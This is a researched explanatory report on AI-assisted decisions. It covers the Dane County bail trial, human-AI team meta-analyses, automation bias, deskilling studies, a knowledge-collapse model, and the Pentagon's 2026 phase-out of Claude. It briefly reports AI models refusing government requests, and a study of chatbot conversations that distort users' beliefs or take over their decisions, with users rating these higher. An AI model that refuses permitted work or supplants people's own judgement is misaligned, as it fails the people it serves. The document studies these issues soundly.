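Survey participants lose nothing by being wrong, so evidence from real decisions matters more. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on age and criminal history. The score estimates the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly selected cases and decided another 943 without it.

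Seeing the formula's recommendation raised the share of cases in which the judge's decision matched it from 69.9% to 75.5%. Overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, although the formula recommended it in more than a third of cases.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. A judge can err by releasing someone who goes on to offend, or by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well if released. We can't observe the second mistake, because nobody knows what the person would have done. Randomisation avoids this problem.

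In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 750 people from each of two groups of 1,000 arrestees, seeing the score for only one group. Without the score, 150 of those released offend, and with it 140 do. U is the unknown number in each group who would behave well if released. Without the score, 600 of those released behave well, so U − 600 others wrongly face bail, and the judge makes 150 + (U − 600) mistakes. With the score, 610 behave well, and the judge makes 140 + (U − 610) mistakes. Random assignment makes U about the same in both groups, so it cancels out, and the score has prevented 20 mistakes.

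In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also estimated that following the formula automatically would have produced worse results than the judge's decisions, mainly because the county would have demanded bail from more people who would have behaved well. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was available, and these disagreements seem to have been useful. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results, though a test from 2024 is weak evidence about current models.

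An average effect can hide differences between groups. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from this trial, found suggestive evidence that the score led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky. Other courts may respond differently, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomised trial, in Utah, to evaluate and improve the same tool. But the lack of a large effect is typical so far. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A court that rarely changes its decisions because of a score probably does not depend on it, and could stop using it without much loss.

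### Better than a person, worse than the machine

Across many tasks, people do better with AI advice than without it, but often not as well as the AI would do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured each difference with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on this measure, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The combination did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

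The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

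In a yes-or-no decision, overruling a system improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. For example, if participants had overruled the hotel-review system in 20 cases out of 100 and been right in eight, they would have corrected eight mistakes and introduced twelve, which would produce the drop from 73% to 69%. An agency can follow up the cases in which its own staff overruled the system to see how often they were right, which is much more informative than counting overrides.

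Few of those experiments used the language models that institutions are now buying. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. They found a similar pattern, with people using AI outperforming people alone by 0.53 but falling 0.35 short of the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small human audits. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the models tested were probably older than those in use now.

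If newer models are better at these tasks, human review could reduce accuracy more than it did in the experiments. For most institutions, that wouldn't by itself justify removing the reviewer. An experiment has a fixed set of cases with known right answers, whereas an agency may meet cases unlike any on which it tested the system. Accuracy also doesn't settle how a judge should weigh a defendant's freedom against a risk to the public.

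### Handing over judgement to a chatbot

A score addresses one narrow question, but people can also get advice from a language model on what to value, what to do and how to word it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people let a model direct them in these ways. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using a method that kept humans from reading the transcripts. Another instance of the model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over decisions that should reflect their values.

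Each of these problems was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software. In the most striking cases, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent Claude's words unchanged. Some later expressed regret, for example by saying "it wasn't me".

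The researchers found signs of actual, not just potential, harm in only 0.018% of conversations, in which someone appeared to have acted against their own values. They regard this as a lower bound, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study covers consumers rather than officials, so it can't show how often caseworkers ask a chatbot whether a family deserves an exemption.

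Users gave higher ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind, which may be the most relevant finding for institutions. Companies often use such ratings to train their models. An agency that chose an assistant mainly by asking staff which one they liked could likewise end up with one that makes more of their decisions for them.

### Green's objection to human oversight

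Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others emphasise the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that a person can recognise when the system is wrong, but Green argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this. In London, for example, police officers judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

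He then argues that an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because oversight rules help to legitimise systems that governments ought to have rejected. An agency might hesitate to buy a system with a high error rate, but a promise that an official will check every case makes the purchase look responsible. The official cannot check the cases well, so the errors remain, and the official takes the blame while the agency escapes scrutiny.

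Green's objection applies even to rules that expect people to overrule the system regularly. Some guidance treats constant agreement with the system as a sign that the human role is only nominal. Green replies that if a system needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it, because people are poor at choosing which outputs to correct.

His first claim, that people are poor overseers, rests on many experiments. His second, that oversight rules lead governments to adopt bad systems, is harder to test because it requires knowing what agencies would have bought without the rules. The claim is plausible where an agency defends a purchase by citing human review.

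Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments show how people perform under particular conditions, which institutions can change. Green himself mentions a counterexample, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of a screening tool's errors. The West Point results suggest that training might help, and accountability can reduce over-reliance. How work is divided may matter too. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause.

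Some popular remedies have worked less well. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system, and experiments in which explanations of the AI's reasoning made people trust wrong recommendations more. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect, while the 2026 one found that people improved more when they received explanations. Kahn and colleagues point to research favouring designs that make users verify outputs. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a system can therefore make its remaining errors harder for a reviewer to catch.

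This reply weakens the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but much of Green's practical advice still holds. He would let government agencies adopt an algorithm, but only after they show that their proposed form of oversight works and obtain public approval. If the quality of oversight depends on the interface, the training and the incentives, an agency has even more reason to test them with its own staff.

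### Fewer cases, more time

A reviewer can improve decisions by having information that the system lacks, or by being better at part of the task. The reviewer also needs enough time to use that advantage, and must be able to disagree without being punished. To catch errors of omission, reviewers need to see some cases that the system did not flag, such as the 15 randomly chosen files at the benefits agency.

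Time is often the hardest of these to provide. The five people who review 600 alerts an hour have thirty seconds for each. If the tool is wrong about 30 of the alerts, the reviewers might catch three of those errors but wrongly overrule six correct outputs, which would raise the number of errors to 33. They could instead spend five minutes on each of the 60 alerts for which the tool's output is least certain. If those alerts included 15 of the 30 errors, and the reviewers corrected 12 of them but introduced two new ones, the total would fall to 20.

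The figures are invented. The second arrangement works only if the tool's uncertainty predicts its mistakes well, and it leaves 540 alerts an hour that nobody reviews. An institution that chose this arrangement would have to admit that it had automated those decisions and justify doing so with the tool's track record.

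## Do people and organisations lose the skills to decide without AI?

People can correct an AI system, or take over from it, only while they still know how to do the work themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and power plants, and argued that automation can expand operators' problems instead of removing them. Once a control system makes the routine adjustments, operators mostly watch it until something happens that it can't handle. They then have to take over in the most difficult conditions, without the daily practice that used to prepare them. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

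How much practice people lose depends on how the institution divides the work. Suppose a hospital has 20 radiologists who each read 5,000 scans a year, 250 of them difficult. If software takes over the routine scans and the hospital keeps five radiologists for the difficult ones, each will read 1,000 difficult scans a year and may get better at them. If the software reads every scan and the radiologists only watch for failures, they may go months without interpreting a difficult scan themselves. Under either arrangement, trainees can no longer learn on the routine scans.

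An institution can lose the ability to decide without AI if experienced staff get worse at a task they no longer practise, newcomers fail to learn it, or the organisation loses track of why it decides as it does. The decline in individual skill may show within months, but the gap in training can stay hidden until the experienced staff retire.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct measurements come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced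 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 60 per 1,000 procedures.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study offering direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI. It cautions that the study was not randomised, so a seasonal effect, a trend over time or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop. A change in patients seems the least likely of these, because *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* reports that detection fell even though patient and procedural factors would normally have favoured a higher rate.

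A Norwegian trial has since found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers accounted for differences between endoscopists, the less experienced group performed almost the same after AI as before it.

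These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian endoscopists includes a fall of about five percentage points, which is close to the Polish figure. AI also gave them no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it enough to stop searching carefully. Three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer procedures each after the AI was removed, too few to reveal much about any of them. Neither study compared its endoscopists with colleagues who never used AI. Deskilling among experienced doctors is therefore plausible but not established. A hospital could check for it by tracking detection rates in its own unassisted procedures.

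The Norwegian trial also shows that removing AI can make results worse even if nobody has lost any skill. The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with the software, but they didn't keep a significant improvement without it. A hospital that had come to expect the higher detection rate would lose it after removing the software.

### Learning with an assistant

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists' views, defines deskilling as the decline of skills a clinician already had. By that definition, trainees who never learn a skill have not been deskilled, but their employer still ends up without anyone who can do the task.

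*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment on how AI affects learning. The participants were 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, an add-on for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them could ask for help from an AI assistant, which could produce the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

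The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship under which Shen did the work. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%, so it may be slightly smaller. The AI group was not significantly faster. Its scores trailed most on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without an assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them.

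How participants used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. They took 22 minutes, only slightly longer than the 19.5 minutes taken by those who left all the coding to it. These groups are very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

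Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last a month on the job. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that need less input from the user to reduce learning further, but did not test this.

Their pilot studies show that it can be hard to get trainees to practise without AI. In two of them, between 25% and 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Measuring learning outside the laboratory is even harder. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it. Assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the researchers could not attribute the gap to AI.

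Trainees may also lose the tasks they once learned from. In a model by the economist Enrique Ide, firms that automate entry-level work can harm long-term growth, because novices no longer pick up unwritten knowledge from experts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could erode the knowledge of a whole community.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

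In one model, a good decision combines general and specific knowledge. A doctor needs to understand both diseases in general and this patient in particular. By working hard on a case, the doctor learns about the patient and also adds slightly to what the profession knows. The doctor's reward comes almost entirely from learning about the patient, since the addition to general knowledge mostly benefits other people. AI that gives accurate advice about the patient therefore makes the hard work less worthwhile. Each doctor can sensibly put less work into each case, and their decisions may even improve at first, but the profession as a whole learns less.

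General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. If X is the current stock of general knowledge, C is what people's efforts add to it and D is how fast the world changes, then the next generation's stock is found from

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + C) + D.

Suppose the stock of general knowledge, X, is 5 and D is 0.1. People then have to contribute 5 to keep the stock at 5. Their contribution raises it to 10, and D brings it back to 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI reduces their contribution to 2, the stock rises only to 7 and then falls to about 4.1. Specific knowledge is worth less to people with less general knowledge, so the next generation makes even less effort to learn, and the stock may fall again.

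Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond when effort pays less, which economists call the elasticity of effort. With an elasticity of 4, a 1% fall in the return to effort reduces effort by about 4%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it cuts the return to effort by about 30% and cuts the contribution needed to maintain the stock to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls only to half, which is more than needed, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps declining.

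If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge without eliminating it. Above 4, general knowledge collapses if its stock drops below a critical level, and that level rises as AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, it collapses however large the initial stock. The AI's advice then becomes useless too, because the model assumes that nobody can benefit from specific knowledge without general knowledge.

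People in the model are best off with moderately accurate AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy of permanently limiting its accuracy. If necessary, a temporary moratorium comes first so that people can rebuild the stock of knowledge. The moratorium works only if enough knowledge remains to rebuild from.

The mathematics shows that a collapse is possible, but not that one is likely. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. It cites a 25% fall in knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. That fall fits the model, in which people contribute less, but it does not show how close any community is to a tipping point. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, adds that where learning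 is harder to displace, as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it.

Another objection in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension of their model, in which knowledge can settle at a low level but no longer disappears. They accept that AI can make real discoveries where a machine can check the answer, as with formal mathematical proofs. A benefits office has no comparable way to check whether refusing a claim was fair.

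Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations, in which older people pass on what they know. This omission matters for institutions that still employ their long-serving staff, who do much of the teaching. Institutions also have more control over learning than the individuals in the model. A hospital can pay its doctors to study difficult cases and write up their findings, because it benefits when they share that knowledge with colleagues. It has less reason to pay for knowledge that mainly helps other hospitals.

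### Forgetting the reasons

Organisations also store knowledge in their rules, and they can lose the reasons for them. Suppose a benefits agency always telephones claimants before stopping a payment, because it once cut off a man who was in hospital and couldn't open his post. If the agency replaces its procedures with an AI model that recommends which payments to stop, the calls may end without anyone remembering why they began. The loss could be greater if organisations all rely on the same AI model. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a separate theoretical model, that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one worsens learning about at least one of the things people need to know.

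Some scholars of international politics fear a similar loss, which they call "institutional atrophy", in how states decide to go to war. They argue that a state can learn by examining its past decisions and changing its procedures, so that the lessons survive when officials leave. For example, Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, announced in 2009, concluded in 2016 that Britain had gone to war before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how its security officials share and challenge advice.

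Suppose a future government goes to war because its AI systems rated an attack by a neighbour as imminent, and it later turns out that the neighbour had not planned one. An inquiry might find that the systems had replaced both the meetings where officials used to question intelligence and the records of those meetings. If nobody could explain the ratings, the inquiry would struggle to identify what to correct. Managers might also have stopped allowing time to check the warnings because checking seemed redundant, which would have made automation bias part of official procedure. Even if the government wanted to change course, its systems, trained on past conflicts, might keep assessing new crises in the old way.

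The scholars are mainly concerned about restraint in war. Ethical and legal norms permit war only in narrow circumstances, such as self-defence, and other states respond to violations partly by criticising them publicly. A government that cannot work out why it went wrong struggles to reform, even if its leaders accept the criticism.

This argument is about what could happen, and its proponents do not identify a state that has lost the capacity to learn in this way. Decisions about war were often opaque before AI. An inquiry might find an AI system easier to examine than a minister, because it can rerun the system with different inputs to see which ones changed the rating. That would require the government to have kept the exact version of the system and the data it used.

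### Skills worth keeping

Societies have given up many skills without much harm. Few people can now navigate by the stars or work out a square root on paper. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites the long history of similar alarms as one reason to doubt the collapse model. That history is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a danger.

Calculators, however, replaced mental arithmetic under unusually favourable conditions. Calculators almost never make mistakes, anyone can check one against another, and a shop whose calculator breaks can buy a new one the same day. An agency whose fraud-scoring system fails may not notice for months, and then need months more to test a replacement.

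An institution needs to keep a skill as a fallback if people would need it before they could relearn it and nothing else could do the job in the meantime. A court whose clerks have forgotten how to draft orders from templates can probably accept a few days' delay while they relearn, but an endoscopist whose software fails halfway through a procedure can't wait, because the patient is already on the table. The institution needs only enough people with such a skill to handle the decisions that can't be delayed.

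Staff also need the skills to notice when a system that is still running has gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin expect that as AI improves, programmers will have less need to remember exact syntax but will still have to read code, find errors and understand the underlying concepts. Benefits caseworkers could similarly forget the codes on a form, but they would still need to know who is entitled to what and recognise an income figure that can't be right. In the programming experiment, participants with AI fell furthest behind those without it at finding errors, the skill they would need most when checking the AI's work.

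## What happens when an institution has to stop using an AI system?

Institutions rarely have to give up an AI system they use widely, so there is little direct evidence of what happens when they do. The largest case began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the entire US government to stop using Claude and Anthropic's other products. Some civilian offices changed tools with little trouble. The Defense Department needed more than seven months, even though its own leaders had threatened to break with Anthropic.

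### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for supplying it to the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

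Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. The Pentagon can already collect a great deal of information about people, from social media posts to concealed weapons permits, as Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains, and AI could greatly expand that power. On weapons, Anthropic objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

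Pentagon officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that internal policies restricted fully autonomous weapons, so they saw no need to give a supplier a written promise. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) also objected that the two categories had wide grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate each use with a company or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Pentagon refused to let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military.

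The fear of a sudden block had a weak technical basis. The district court found that the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them on the Pentagon's version of Claude and couldn't directly see how the department used it. But a company can decline to renew a contract or to supply the next model, which matters more to a customer with no other supplier.

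The two sides appeared close to a compromise. According to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the Pentagon offered to acknowledge in writing the laws and policies that limit both uses, but Anthropic rejected the offer because the accompanying legal language would have let the military disregard the limits. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He also told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other vendors to choose from, which is hard to reconcile with his threat to use emergency powers to keep Claude.

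### Six months to leave

Trump's order gave the military six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and two sources told CBS News that the American military used Claude in its strikes. Hegseth's formal designation followed in the first week of March. The government had taken similar action against foreign companies such as Huawei, but never against an American one.

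On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the order extended to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", and commanders who wanted one had to submit a plan for managing the risk. The department also told its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic.

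Together these instructions amounted to a withdrawal test, because a commander had to work out which activities would fail without Claude and show that nothing else could do the job. The Pentagon ran this test only after it had decided to stop using Claude, at the start of a war, when finding out was most disruptive. In court, Anthropic pointed to a related contradiction: the department called the company's product a security risk and barred other contractors from using it, yet required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

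### What Claude was doing

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the military's classified network and was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

Claude was hard to remove from the Pentagon's Maven Smart System because engineers had built many of the system's prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Maven, a Palantir platform, gathers intelligence from many sources and helps analysts identify targets. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites a source who expected Palantir to have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. A prompt tuned to one model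 may produce worse results with another, so engineers need to retest even the parts they keep.

Estimates of how long this would take varied widely. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026) cites sources who told Defense One that replacing Claude's capabilities could take three months or longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate, telling Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

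If Saunders was right, the deadline would have fallen six months to a year before some of the replacements were ready. An institution in that position can go without a replacement for a time, extend the deadline or speed up the checks. The Pentagon finished sooner than he predicted, perhaps because he was too pessimistic about the systems involved or because officials shortened certification. Shortened certification would be worrying in any rushed removal, because it could replace a known system with one that nobody has tested properly.

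### Resistance from users

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. One contractor told Reuters that the Pentagon's career technology staff "hate this move because they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". He thought Claude was the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Another official said that colleagues were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

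Some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets went back to older methods, in some cases doing the work by hand in Microsoft Excel. Those offices therefore had some fallback, though the official who described the change considered it wasteful. Reuters does not report how much longer the manual work took or whether it produced more mistakes.

Others stalled, including some Pentagon staff who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create new workflows, which would make the eventual removal harder. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to rebuild around another company's model or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The second choice is reasonable if a settlement is likely, but it leaves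 less money and effort for making the replacement work.

This resistance is only partial evidence of dependence. Workers can resent losing a tool they like even when they could manage without it, and a preference for Claude over Grok doesn't show that an office could not make its decisions with Grok. The need to rebuild and recertify work is stronger evidence, because it would have existed even if workers had welcomed the change.

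### New suppliers

The Pentagon found new suppliers well before it had removed the old one, Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement soon after the talks with Anthropic broke down, and the department also signed with Google and xAI. By June it was testing models from all three as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Once an agreement permits the use of a model, staff still have to connect it to the classified network, rebuild their workflows and check the results.

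On 10 September, a week after the March memo's deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said the transition was about 90% complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either.

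That contradicts what the contractor told Reuters in the spring. Michael and the contractor may both be honest, since the models changed in between, but Michael had an obvious interest in describing the switch as a success. An official who spoke to Vincent anonymously was less satisfied with the government's tools. The official could do in 20 minutes at home, with a personal Claude subscription, what took four hours on government systems. Most of that gap seems to come from things the official could not do on the Pentagon's general AI platform, such as build agents or connect it to an inbox, so it is weak evidence about which company's model is better.

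In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the Pentagon had still been using Claude the week before for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting. They said Claude was part of Maven, where it helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers. One said staff had used Anthropic's tools, including its newer Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

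If the BBC's sources are right about Maven, Michael was wrong in September to say that the platform had moved months earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, supported Michael's version on 11 October, saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. But Sankar's company sells the platform, and he told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch models was driving its growth. The accounts could also be compatible if most of Maven had moved but a few users or functions had not. Either way, the Pentagon missed its own deadline by at least a month and did not explain why.

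### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had designated it under two different laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process before acting. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could access the model once the military had installed it. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. She objected to the broad penalties, including the ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

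On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The judges also cited times when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. In April the same court had declined to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

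The court in Washington deferred to the defence secretary on what a supplier might do, while Lin looked for evidence that this supplier would do it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Washington court's approach on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable for a dependent customer, but it is also a reason for caution about the replacements, since most suppliers of AI models could refuse a request or ship a bad update.

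The rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Case*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Relations had also improved a little. TVN24 notes that Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude. So for eight months, anyone planning a replacement had to allow for a judge or a president making it unnecessary.

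### Why some offices switched faster

Civilian agencies had an easier time. The roughly 100 Treasury engineers who used Claude switched easily, and the State Department's chatbot already ran on several models, so losing one left the others in place. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled a tool its staff had received only a few months earlier.

Much of the difference came from whether a substitute was available. A civilian office could switch to other models that the government had already approved, often at a nominal price. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. Any alternative first had to pass security checks, and Anthropic had been cleared to support classified projects only after 18 months of vetting.

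How much people had built on the model mattered too. Maven's engineers had to find, adapt and test every workflow that relied on Claude while analysts used the platform in a war. The Marine Corps used the same platform, but by 20 March, two weeks after the memo, one of its colonels had told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Corps would not be using Claude in Maven. He was describing a policy, and the Corps may have had little built on Claude to begin with. Still, the example suggests that two users of one product can face very different amounts of work when they stop using a model.

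These causes are difficult to separate because the classified systems had fewer substitutes, were more deeply embedded and were used for more urgent work. Motivation also differed. Military staff who preferred Claude and expected a settlement had reasons to use their full six months, so how long the removal took is a poor measure of how long it needed to take.

### One model fewer, or none

The Pentagon became more dependent on the Maven AI platform even as it removed Claude and changed supplier. On 9 March, three days after the removal memo, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, told commanders that Maven would become a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding across the armed forces. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* quotes him as wanting to make "AI-enabled decision-making" the cornerstone of the department's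 strategy.

Sankar's figures give a rough idea of what removing the platform itself would involve. He says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. To produce such a plan every day by the old method, the military would need 700 planners, in 14 teams of 50, with one team finishing each day. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT inside Maven requires none of those people. Palantir has a strong incentive to make the difference look large, and the calculation assumes that commanders would insist on the same number of strikes. They could instead accept fewer strikes, which would be a real loss to them and perhaps a gain to others. Either way, successfully switching models is weak evidence that an institution could cope with a halt to all of them.

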